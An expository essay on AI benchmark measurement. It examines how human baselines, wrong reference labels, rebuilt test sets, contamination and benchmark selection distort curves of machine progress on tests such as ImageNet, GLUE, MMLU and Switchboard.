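The 86.8% human score is for the original test set. On the development set, which researchers use to check systems before the final test, the same method gave 90.5%. *NewsQA* reports 80.7% from a different method. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) uses 91.2% and dates machines passing the human score to September 2018. Machine scores were only three points below 80.7% in November 2016 and were rising fast, so they probably passed that figure more than a year before September 2018.

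GLUE had no human baseline for its first 13 months. For *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) then hired crowd workers, who read brief instructions and practised on 20 examples of each task. Five workers labelled each of up to 500 test examples per task, and the majority answer counted. The human average was 87.1. The best machine scored 83.9 in late May 2019, and machines passed the human average the next month.

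People's 3.2-point lead over the machine came from one small task, WNLI, which involves working out what a pronoun refers to and has fewer than 150 test examples. People scored 95.9 on it and the machine scored 65.1. On the other eight tasks, the machine already matched people, with both averaging about 86.

Nangia and Bowman call their estimate of human performance conservative, with good reason. In one task, workers judged whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing, and they scored 12.6 points below BERT on F1. BERT had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs, while Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write short instructions for the workers that matched the official labels. In another task, the workers judged whether sentences were grammatical and scored 66.4, while linguistics PhD students in an earlier study had scored 71.3.

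They also ran two checks on how much the training difference mattered:

- On the examples where all five workers agreed, people averaged 93.7 and BERT 83.5, a gap of 10.2 points instead of 6.6.
- With at most 500 training examples per task, BERT's score on the full test fell from 80.5 to 68.5.

The second check shows that people learn these tasks from far fewer examples than the systems do. It is weaker evidence of whether people or trained systems perform the tasks better, because a company can train its system on as much data as it likes.

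### The dispute over "superhuman" scores

By 2023, machines outscored people on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) argues that the comparisons were unfair to people because of how the human scores were measured. On almost every task, machines took the whole test while people took only a sample, in one case 3% of the questions. Some human scores were majority votes and others were averages of individuals. Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and the paper suggests that poorly paid workers did not try as hard.

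Wrong reference answers also put people at a disadvantage. One SuperGLUE passage states that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer to "is it bad to wash your hair with shower gel" is "true". A person who understands the passage loses the point, while a system may have learned patterns in the data that lead it to the official answer.

Testing people on a random sample of questions adds noise but doesn't favour people or machines. On the yes-or-no task with 100 human-tested questions, people scored 89.0% and the best machine 92.4%, but chance could move the human score by about 6 points. Some other choices favoured people. A majority vote usually beats a typical individual, and *SuperGLUE* (2019) describes admitting only workers who did at least as well as the median during practice. Declerck and colleagues therefore conclude that it is unclear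 from this evidence whether people are still better than machines.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) cites a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, which found that human baselines in AI testing, not only in language tests, often rely on small or convenience samples, use different questions for people and machines, and lack uncertainty estimates.

In defence of rough baselines, their makers often wanted only a rough answer. Nangia and Bowman wanted to know whether GLUE had room left for progress, and Microsoft wanted to know what ordinary professional transcription was like. When people score 90% and machines 50%, an error of five points in the human score hardly matters. It matters once the curve comes close to the baseline, and how much depends on the curve's slope:

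$$\text{shift in date} \approx \frac{\text{difference between human scores}}{\text{machine improvement per year}}$$

On ImageNet, the informal median and the trained labeller's score are 14 points apart. Machines were improving by about 4 points a year, so the choice of human baseline moves the date when they matched humans by about three years. On Switchboard, the two human error rates, 5.1% and 4%, are 1.1 points apart. But machine error fell by only 0.2 points a year from 2017 to 2021, so at that rate the choice would move the date by more than five years. A rough baseline is therefore good enough when machines are improving quickly, but can be badly misleading when progress is slow.

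### Human baselines in 2026

Papers still report human scores poorly. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 101 papers that introduced visual question-answering tests. About half gave no human score, and another 28% gave one without saying how many people took part. Only one paper stated a time limit.

The team then measured how much such testing details affect human scores. Participants answered 960 questions from ten of these tests, each with two possible answers. When they saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question, they got 66.9% right. When they read the question first and looked at the picture for as long as they liked, they got 81.0%. Of 20 AI models, 13 scored above 66.9% and 6 scored above 81.0%.

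Even in the better condition, people scored 60.6% on V*, a test of small details in large photographs, while the test's makers had reported a human score of 98.95%. Kang and colleagues used only a sample of the questions, and their participants could not zoom in, so some targets may have been too small to see. The researchers recommend showing people the question first, giving them unlimited time, and allowing zoom on tests that depend on detail.

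Other proposals concern who takes the test and what developers disclose. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI developers, calls for them to report the number of participants in the human baseline, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them and what resources they could use, or to explain why there is no baseline. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education under the same conditions as the AI. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* proposes dropping the single baseline and reporting where a system falls in the whole range of human performance.

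Testing a representative sample of adults would make human baselines easier to compare, but those baselines would be low on specialised tests. On ImageNet, these adults would presumably score closer to AI Impacts' five participants than to someone who had practised on 500 images, which would mean that machines matched them around 2012. Humanity's Last Exam has no human baseline, but most adults would probably get very few questions right. The best model scored 8% when the test was published, so machines may already have been ahead of most adults.

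## Experiments that relabel or rebuild a test

People also supply a test's reference answers, and some of those answers are wrong. Suppose 6% are wrong and a system gets no credit on those items. A system that is right 98% of the time then scores 92.1% (98% of 94%), and a later system that is right 99.5% of the time scores 93.5%. The later system makes only a quarter as many real mistakes, but its score is just 1.4 points higher, so the curve looks flat.

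More generally, let $q$ be the share of items with a wrong reference answer and $a$ the system's accuracy on the other items. Let $m$ be the share of wrongly labelled items on which the system gives the same wrong answer as the reference. Then

$$\text{score} = (1-q)\,a + q\,m$$

A perfect system never repeats a wrong answer, so its $m$ is 0 and it scores $1-q$, the test's ceiling. A system that has learned the labellers' mistakes has a higher $m$ and can score above that ceiling.

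Researchers measure these effects by relabelling a test, which means correcting its answers and rescoring the same systems. They can also rebuild the test by collecting new items with the original method.

### Wrong labels in well-known test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets. Checking every item by hand would have cost too much, so they had a trained classifier flag the labels it found least plausible. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item, except in the two largest sets, where they reviewed only a sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average, about half of the flagged labels failed this check.

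| Test set | Content | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 categories | 0.5% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 1.4% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 2.9% |
| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 categories | 5.8% |
| QuickDraw | sketches | 10.1% |

An average of 3.3% of labels were wrong across the ten test sets. MNIST has 15 wrong labels by this count, but the 2020 record is nine errors, so the record system must have matched at least six of the labels that the workers rejected. Some of those digits may be so badly written that either answer is defensible. Still, a gain of a few digits at this level may have little to do with reading digits better.

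The ImageNet figure is too low because the classifier missed many errors. Experts who spent about a minute on each image found problems with 16% of a sample of images the classifier had not flagged, which puts the total near 20%. In more than half of these cases, the picture also showed something else from the 1,000 categories, so the official label was incomplete but not false.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with seven annotators they had trained. They found that about 12% of the official labels are wrong, including those for the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any category. A third of the images have more than one valid label. The estimates of 6%, 12% and 20% therefore differ partly because the researchers disagree about what counts as an error.

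If 12% of the original labels are wrong, a perfect system can score at most 88% on them. The record for single-guess accuracy is 91%, so the best systems already exceed that limit.

### How systems learn the labels' mistakes

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, had found signs of this six years earlier. They collected suggested labels from several image recognition systems and asked five people per image which suggestions were correct. A system's single guess counted as right if it matched any accepted label.

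| System | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 79.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.2% | 84.8% |
| Noisy Student | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| The official labels themselves | 100% | 90.0% |

Noisy Student, a Google system, predicted the new labels slightly better than ImageNet's own labels did. The table also shows that a smaller share of later gains on the original labels carried over to the new ones. From VGG-16 to ResNet-152, accuracy rose by 6.7 points on the original labels and 5.8 on the new ones. From ResNet-152 to Noisy Student, it rose by 10.1 points on the original labels but again by only 5.8 on the new ones.

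Part of this difference arises because scores on the new labels were closer to 100% and had less room to rise. The second improvement cut the remaining errors by 47% on the original labels and by 38% on the new ones. The original labels made recent progress look larger than it was, but most of it was real. People who judged the systems' remaining errors also found that better systems made fewer clear mistakes.

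A system can gain points on pictures with several objects without getting better at recognising them. An image labelled "desktop computer", for example, usually also shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A system that recognised everything in pictures with several objects and named one valid object at random would match the official label 30% of the time. Noisy Student matched it 71% of the time, so it had probably learned which object tends to be the official label.

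Volkov and colleagues' corrected labels allow a more precise comparison between EVA-02, a system trained on ImageNet, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a general model. The last column covers images whose single valid label differs from the official one.

| System | Official labels | Corrected labels | Images with a wrong official label |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 46.1% |

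EVA-02 does much better than GPT-5.4 overall but worse on images whose official label is wrong. Its scores imply that it repeated the official mistake on at least a third of the mislabelled images for which a valid label existed. Any system might make some of these mistakes, such as confusing two nearly identical snakes. But correcting the labels raised GPT-5.4's score by 5 points and EVA-02's by almost nothing, which suggests that EVA-02 had learned many of the errors from its training data.

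Northcutt and colleagues found a larger reversal when they ranked 34 systems only on the ImageNet test images whose labels had been corrected. The top system fell to 29th place and the bottom one, ResNet-18, rose to first. The order hardly changed when they ranked the systems on the whole test with the corrected labels. The researchers suggest that larger networks are better at learning systematic labelling mistakes. The method probably exaggerates the effect, because ResNet-50, a network similar to ResNet-18, had flagged these images and proposed the new labels. ResNet-50 rose from 20th to second.

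### Corrected exam questions

In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts recheck 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.5% of all MMLU questions are faulty. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions were faulty. Some faulty questions have a wrong official answer. Others have no correct option, have several, or make no sense on their own, such as an econometrics question that refers to "equation 16" without including it.

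A model that got every faulty question wrong could score at most about 93.5%, close to the 94% at which Krakauer's curve for MMLU levelled off. A strong model could score somewhat higher, because with four options it will sometimes pick the answer wrongly marked as correct by luck, and it can often guess what an unclear question was supposed to mean.

Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, scored 57% on all the virology questions and 93% on the error-free ones, which moved it from 16th place to first. The change in rank matters less than the change in score, because there were only 43 error-free questions, and first place (93%) and fifth (91%) were one question apart.

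Some other changes are too large for the labels to explain. GPT-4's score on human sexuality fell from 91% to 43%. Removing faulty questions could cause that drop only if most of the questions were faulty. The earlier scores came from a separate testing project, so a difference in procedure is a more likely cause.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that errors from GSM8K and from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, reappear in later benchmarks that reuse their questions. A new test therefore doesn't always remove the ceiling that faulty questions put on scores in the old one.

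### Corrected telephone transcripts

Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, hired a linguist to correct the Switchboard reference transcripts. The linguist could consult four human transcriptions but no machine output. IBM then shared the output of its system, which held the record with a published error rate of 4.3%, so the team could rescore it.

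| Scoring | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Original transcripts and rules | 4.6% |
| Later lists of equivalent words | 4.4% |
| Corrected transcripts | 2.7% |
| Looser rules for contractions, hesitations and "uh-huh" | 2.4% |
| Each side of a call scored as one piece | 2.3% |

Most of the corrections involved contractions. An old script had expanded them all, so the reference transcript had "I am" even where the speaker had said "I'm". The corrected transcripts account for about 1.7 points of the improvement, and most of the rest came from more lenient scoring.

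Spurious errors like these distort results more as error rates fall. Suppose they had added two percentage points to every Switchboard error rate. They would make up a seventh of the 14% measured in the early 2010s but almost half of the 4.3% measured in 2021. The measured rate fell 16% between 2017 and 2021, from 5.1% to 4.3%, but without the spurious errors it would have fallen 26%, from 3.1% to 2.3%.

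No single number can correct the whole curve, because the new scoring affects systems differently. It lowered the error rate of Microsoft's commercial service from 8.6% to 4.5% and that of Amazon's from 8.3% to 5.0%, which moved Microsoft ahead of Amazon.

Under the new scoring, human transcribers at two commercial services had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8%, about twice that of IBM's system. This is stronger evidence than Microsoft's near-tie of 2016 that machines had passed ordinary professional transcribers. It doesn't settle the comparison with IBM's more careful transcribers, whose work the team did not rescore.

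### New images for old tests

Relabelling can't show whether researchers have adapted their systems to one set of images. Thousands of papers report results on the same ImageNet validation images, and developers tend to keep the changes that raise the score. Over the years, this could improve systems' performance on those images without improving it on others.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they drew photographs from the same website and period as the originals and gave crowd workers nearly the same instructions. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet set than on the original, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set.

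| System | Original ImageNet images | New images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet (best on the original) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Chance could move a score on 10,000 images by only about one point, so the drop must have another cause. If developers had gradually fitted their systems to the old images, later systems, with more years of tuning behind them, should lose the most. In fact they lost slightly less. Across all the systems, the ImageNet results lie close to the line

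$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

An improvement from 70% to 80% on the old images corresponded to an improvement from about 57.5% to 68.6% on the new ones, so the gains carried over in full. The systems ranked in almost the same order on both sets. On CIFAR-10, each point gained on the old images corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new ones.

This evidence counts strongly against the idea that ImageNet progress was mostly overfitting. It can't rule out a milder effect, in which reusing the test raised every system's score by the same amount. Recht and colleagues point out that checking this would require hidden images from exactly the same source as the originals.

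MNIST nearly provides such a check. Its makers prepared 60,000 test digits but published only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were later lost. *Cold Case* (2019) reconstructed them from the original government collection. Results on these digits, which nobody had used for tuning, confirmed the trends that Recht and colleagues found.

Recht and colleagues thought the new ImageNet photographs were harder. They knew what share of crowd workers agreed that each one showed the intended object. When they picked only the photographs with the highest agreement, accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test, instead of 12 points lower. The choice of photographs thus changed accuracy by 14 points, as much as the gap between the weaker and stronger networks developed after AlexNet.

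*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why the new photographs were harder even though the team had tried to match the old ones. Each agreement figure came from only about ten workers, so chance affected it considerably. Most candidate photographs were poorer than ImageNet's, which had already been selected. A 75% agreement figure was therefore more likely to be too high by chance for a candidate than for an ImageNet image.

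With 40 workers per image, agreement was 81% for the new photographs and 85% for the old ones. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this difference, only 3.6 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained unexplained, give or take 1.5. Wrong labels may explain some of those 3.6 points. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 new images have a wrong label, though workers probably disagreed about many of these images.

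### Questions written to fool machines

Unlike the new photographs, which were harder by accident, Dynabench's questions were meant to be hard. Its makers started from a test called Adversarial NLI (ANLI). A crowd worker read a passage and wrote a statement that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither, trying to make a particular system choose the wrong one of these three answers. Other people then checked that the worker's answer was correct. After each round, the researchers trained stronger systems, partly on the questions that had fooled the earlier ones, and workers tried to fool the new systems.

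RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT, was one of the systems that scored above 90% on standard tests but stayed below 50% on the later rounds. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) reports RoBERTa scores of 48.9% on the second round and 44.4% on the third.

The way the questions were selected makes the systems look worse than they were. Kiela and colleagues report that in the later rounds, crowd workers fooled the system in fewer than one in ten attempts, so it correctly answered most of the questions written to defeat it. The test includes only the ones it got wrong. The results prove that the systems had weaknesses, but not how common those weaknesses were.

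Newer models do much better.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (2019) | round 3 | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | round 3 | at most 70% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | average of all rounds | 78% |

*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) reports the Llama result, and *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports the DeepSeek result. The last row includes the easier first round, so the gain since 2024 may be smaller than it looks.

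DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 72% on MNLI, one of the standard tests that ANLI was meant to be harder than. The model is unlikely to be worse at easy questions than at hard ones. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 of Llama's supposed errors on MNLI and found some ambiguity in every one. In one case, 31 of 100 people agreed with the model's answer.

*Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) reports the accuracy of three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on MNLI questions that 100 people had answered. Accuracy was 68% to 72% under the loosest requirement for human agreement and 98% to 100% under the strictest. Many of the apparent errors were therefore on questions that people also disagreed about. Earlier systems had trained on hundreds of thousands of MNLI examples and could learn how its labellers usually settled such questions, much as EVA-02 could learn ImageNet's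 labelling patterns.

### Memorised answers

Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, can inflate scores more directly. The most convincing check is to write new items equivalent to the old ones and compare the scores, since a model can't have memorised an item that didn't exist during its training. Recht and colleagues did this for image recognition with new photographs. The main weakness of the method is that the new items may be harder than the old ones. Scores fell by 12 points on the new photographs, but Engstrom and colleagues traced most of that drop to harder images.

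Changing a test's answers, like changing its questions, can help show whether a model has memorised it. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* describes a corrected version of a test in which a system decides which meaning a word has in a sentence. Human reviewers changed the answers to 211 items. A model that had memorised the published answers should have lost points on these items, but GPT-5.5 gained points on 190 of them and lost points on 5.

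This is good evidence that GPT-5.5 wasn't reciting the old answers on those items. But a panel of AI models had helped pick which labels to review, presumably often because the models disagreed with the labels. Such items are the least likely to show memorisation, so the result is weaker evidence about the rest of the test.

Another method is to search the training data for text that also appears in the test. Madaan and colleagues trained two models from scratch and did this for five tests of the same kind as MNLI. They found many overlapping passages but almost no effect on the scores. The passages came from public sources, and reading one doesn't reveal the answer to a question about it.

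Other experiments leave more room to suspect that models had seen the test answers. Gema and colleagues found that some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones in MMLU's law and logic sections. Where the official answer is wrong, this is hard to explain unless the models had seen that answer. It is less surprising where the question only omits something a model could guess, such as that the law in question is American.

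*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* describes a test in which researchers deleted all the nouns, so that "a dog is chasing a ball" becomes roughly "a is chasing a". On MNLI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept about half of its advantage over guessing, after an adjustment for its tendency to repeat one answer. It kept a similar share on ANLI. Either it had memorised some of the items or it used clues in the remaining words, and the score alone doesn't show which.

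### Which distortions flatten a curve and which inflate it

Some scoring errors raise scores, and they can hide the difference between a program that works and one that only passes the test. Programming tests such as HumanEval run a program on a few inputs and accept it if the outputs are right. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites one project that added many more inputs and found that HumanEval had accepted wrong programs. It also cites a 2026 finding that many of the fixes that pass SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, behave differently from the reference solution.

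| Distortion | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers that systems have not learned | flattens it near the ceiling |
| Wrong answers that systems have learned | inflates late gains, even past the ceiling |
| Tests that accept wrong solutions | inflates scores |
| Test items in the training data | inflates scores, perhaps suddenly |
| Items chosen because systems failed them | lowers the start and steepens the climb |
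| Years of tuning on the same test | little sign of inflation on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 or MNIST |

Wrong labels in a test can lower one system's score and inflate another's, depending on whether the system trained on data with the same mistakes. General models mostly don't train on a benchmark's own training set, so label noise is more likely to lower their scores. Contamination is the bigger concern for them, because they train on much more of the web.

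A distortion that changes over time harms a forecast more than a constant one. If a test's photographs are unusually easy, every score is too high, but the trend can still be right. Label noise matters more as models make fewer real errors, and contamination can begin with any new model. Both therefore distort the recent end of the curve most, which is the part forecasters extend.

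## Surveys of many benchmarks at once

ImageNet, Switchboard and GLUE are famous partly because machines did well on them. Researchers have built thousands of other benchmarks, and scores on those may have followed different paths. Two surveys examine large numbers of benchmarks. One sorts score histories by shape, and the other estimates how well each test still separates the leading models.

### The shapes of 1,079 score histories

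Ott and colleagues took their data from Papers With Code, a community website that collected published benchmark results. They covered 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language across 947 tasks. Only 1,935 of these, or 51%, had results from three or more dates. The rest had too few points for a meaningful curve.

To compare the shapes of the curves, the team required each benchmark to have at least five record results over at least a year. Only 654 benchmarks (17% of the total) met this requirement, so well-documented curves are unusual. Because some benchmarks report several measures, such as accuracy and F1, the 654 yielded 1,079 histories.

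| Shape | Histories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early levelling | 378 | 35% |
| Stagnation followed by a burst | 241 | 22% |

ImageNet is the team's example of steady growth. Its curve therefore belongs to the largest group, but most histories look different.

The sorting was done by a self-organising map, a type of neural network that groups similar curves together. Before using it, Ott and colleagues put every history into a standard form:

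1. They filled in a score for every day, repeating the last record until someone beat it.
2. They rescaled the scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1.
3. They resampled each history to the same number of points.

This rescaling keeps the shape of a curve but discards its size and duration. Accuracies of 40%, 60% and 80% become 0, 0.5 and 1, and so do accuracies of 97.0%, 97.5% and 98.0%. A one-year history is drawn as wide as a ten-year one.

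As on the combined chart, the shape of the trend depends on the starting score. MNIST's records from 1998 to 2020 become 0, 0.54, 0.75, 0.83 and 1, a fairly steady climb. If the history had begun with the weakest method of 1998, that year's best result would already be 0.94, and progress on the test would appear to level off early.

"Early levelling" means that scores soon came close to the best recorded result, which may be far below the test's ceiling. The group therefore includes saturated tests, tests that were too hard and tests that researchers abandoned. A burst may reflect only a gap in reporting. If nobody reports a result for two years and then one team does, the repeated daily scores produce a flat line followed by a jump, even if systems were improving all along.

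Gaps of this kind are common in the data. The team picked 20 datasets and found 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them. In a random sample of 365 of these papers, 14 contained a record result that belonged on the curve, which implies about 291 such papers in total. Papers With Code included 95, or about a third. Because the estimate rests on only 14 papers, coverage could plausibly be between a fifth and a half. Missing records make steady progress look like fewer, larger jumps, so the survey may overstate how often progress comes in bursts.

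Ott and colleagues conclude that progress on benchmarks is rather unpredictable. That conclusion probably holds despite these problems, because no single shape accounts for even half of the histories. The exact shares are much less reliable. They would also be hard to update, because Papers With Code disappeared in mid-2025, and *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) reports that some of the site's historical benchmark tables are not fully recoverable, though Ott and colleagues had deposited their own curated copy elsewhere.

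### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text-based language benchmarks, mostly from the reports that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba publish with their models. For each one they calculated a saturation index between 0 and 1, which is high when the top five models score almost the same.

Let $s_1$ be the best score, $s_5$ the fifth best and $n$ the number of test items. The calculation starts by shrinking the test to an "effective" size:

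$$n_{\text{eff}} = n^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5 \text{ by default}$$

With the default setting, this is the square root of $n$. The next formula estimates how much the gap between the two scores could vary by chance, known as its standard error:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{n_{\text{eff}}} + \frac{s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

Dividing the actual gap by the standard error gives $R$, and the index falls as $R$ grows:

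$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}, \qquad \text{index} = e^{-R^2}$$

Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth best 90% on a test of 10,000 items. The effective size is 100, so the standard error is about 4 percentage points. The 2-point gap is about half a standard error ($R = 0.49$), and the index is 0.78. Akhtar and colleagues class an index of 0.7 or more as high or very high saturation, so this test counts as saturated.

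With the full sample size ($\alpha = 1$), the standard error shrinks to 0.4 points, so the same gap is almost five standard errors and the index is practically 0. The test goes from saturated to clearly able to separate the models, even though the scores haven't changed.

Real benchmarks behave much the same way. The table compares the published index for five of them with the value the full sample size would give.

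| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Index, default | Index, full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (regularly updated questions) | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | about 0 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | about 0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | about 0 |

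Akhtar and colleagues tested this sensitivity. Switching to the full sample size left the benchmarks in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 11 of the 60 (18%) stayed in the same one of the five saturation categories. The index is therefore fairly good for ranking tests by saturation but poor for counting how many are saturated. The survey's headline result, that 29 of 60 benchmarks are saturated, is such a count. Using the full sample size lowers the index wherever there is any gap, so the count would fall, perhaps by a lot.

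Shrinking the sample is defensible. The benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise almost never count as saturated. Scores also vary for reasons that adding items doesn't fix, such as the wording of the instructions or wrong reference answers. But taking the square root of the number of items is a compromise and doesn't estimate that extra noise. At the default setting, the 11.4-point gap on Humanity's Last Exam is only 1.2 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96, even though it amounts to about 285 questions and few people would attribute it to chance.

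The cutoff of 0.7 errs in the other direction, because it requires a gap of less than 0.6 standard errors, which is much stricter than requiring that the gap not be statistically significant. On MATH-500, first and fifth place are five questions apart. Even at the full sample size, that gap is only 1.4 standard errors, so a standard significance test could not distinguish the two models. Yet the benchmark's index of 0.14 puts it in the "low saturation" category.

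The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. Its formula treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so the leading model always appears to have reached it. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues interpret this as stagnation, and a better kind of model could spread the scores out again.

### Age, size and secrecy

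Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. That difference by itself could easily be due to chance. Age looks more important in a regression that includes all the benchmarks' properties, where it and the number of test items had the most consistent effects. Citation counts had no clear relationship with saturation once the researchers controlled for age.

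Part of the size effect is built into the formula, because a larger $n$ lowers the index for any given gap. The age effect doesn't have this problem, and the survey may understate it. To be included, most of the benchmarks had to appear in at least five company reports from 2022 to 2025. Companies had presumably stopped reporting many older, saturated tests by then, so the old tests in the sample may be unusually durable.

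The 43% figure may be more striking. If it is roughly right, many tests stop separating the best models within two years, and comparatively few more do so in the years after that. Outside language and vision, *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) finds that tests of robots handling objects, if they were hard at release, saturated 7 to 21 months later. It uses a different definition, under which a test is saturated once the best system has at least an even chance of success on 90% of the tasks, so the best systems can still fail often on a saturated test.

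Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that keeping test items private does little to prevent saturation, but the evidence is thin because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. About half of all the benchmarks were saturated, so if privacy made no difference, there would still be a 6% chance of finding none of the four saturated, and even that result would not have been convincing evidence that privacy helps. The survey found no clear benefit from privacy, but it included too few private benchmarks to rule one out. Privacy can also keep models from memorising answers, so scores can be valid even on a test that no longer distinguishes between models.

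Multilingual tests looked more durable than English ones, but they were on average 16 months younger, which explains most of the difference. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Expert authorship is therefore a more promising explanation for durability, but experts also tend to write harder questions, and the survey can't show whether expertise or difficulty is responsible.

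### How selection changes the apparent speed of progress

Both surveys include only tests that someone built, other researchers kept using, and a chart maker chose, so neither is a random sample of the things machines might learn to do. Each of these choices affects how fast progress seems.

*SuperGLUE* describes how its makers chose eight tasks from about 30 proposals, which they gathered through a public call. They wanted tasks that were beyond the best existing systems but solvable by most college-educated English speakers, with automatic scoring and public training data. They discarded proposals with unsuitable licences or formats, tried the rest on BERT and on people, and dropped any that were too easy for BERT or too hard for people without extensive training.

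Collections of benchmarks leave out tasks that machines mastered long ago and tasks that look hopeless. Scores on these tasks would appear as flat lines at the top and bottom of a chart. The remaining tasks are those on which scores are most likely to move, so the collection overstates how fast machine abilities improve overall.

Test makers also try to build tests on which systems score low at first. Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics* advises them to remove the parts that systems have already solved and to show that a new method can make some progress. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a starting accuracy of 0.1% to 10% for the best models. It also cites Ofir Press, a creator of SWE-bench, who suggests questions so hard that a model three times better would still score zero.

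It isn't clear whether low starting scores make tests saturate faster or slower. A lower start leaves further to climb, which should make a test last longer. But when makers remove every question that a particular model answers correctly, as the makers of Humanity's Last Exam did, some early gains come easily. People also disagree about whether makers should aim for low scores. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 argues that makers should instead ask how someone could maximise the score, since developers will eventually find the simplest way to do so.

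Some of the fastest progress never appears on a curve because models solve the tasks before the test is released. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the engineer Tom Adamczewski describes building MirrorCode, in which a model has to recreate an existing program without seeing its code. By the time of the interview, before the test's release, models could already do many of the early tasks. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, suggests publishing a small sample of a planned test first and moving on if models solve it. This saves effort, but the abilities that improved fastest may then have no published curve, which makes progress look slower than it was.

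Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) describe in *The Benchmark Lottery* how some benchmarks fail to catch on because the field already has too many or because they are awkward to use, while others become popular after one influential paper uses them. Researchers also abandon tests that leave little room for improvement. Wei writes in *Successful language model evals* that people stopped using GLUE and SuperGLUE once it was hard to show big gains on them.

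Dropping tests that have stalled makes progress look faster. A hard test that researchers abandon after two attempts can't meet Ott and colleagues' requirement of five results, so their count leaves it out. But abandonment can also hide progress, as it did on NIST's old telephone tests during the decade when nobody used them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes a "benchmark treadmill", in which models solve the easy items first, the test becomes less informative, and researchers replace it. An average over the tests in current use therefore keeps dropping tests whose scores have levelled off and adding new ones whose scores can still rise, which makes progress look faster and more lasting than it was on any single test.

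In graph machine learning, where systems learn from networks such as linked web pages, *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) finds that old datasets with known problems are becoming more popular. Papers in this field also often compare new methods with weak versions of old ones. In 57% of the papers that used one such dataset, called Cornell, every more elaborate method scored below the best known result from a simple neural network. A paper can therefore report an improvement without raising the best known score.

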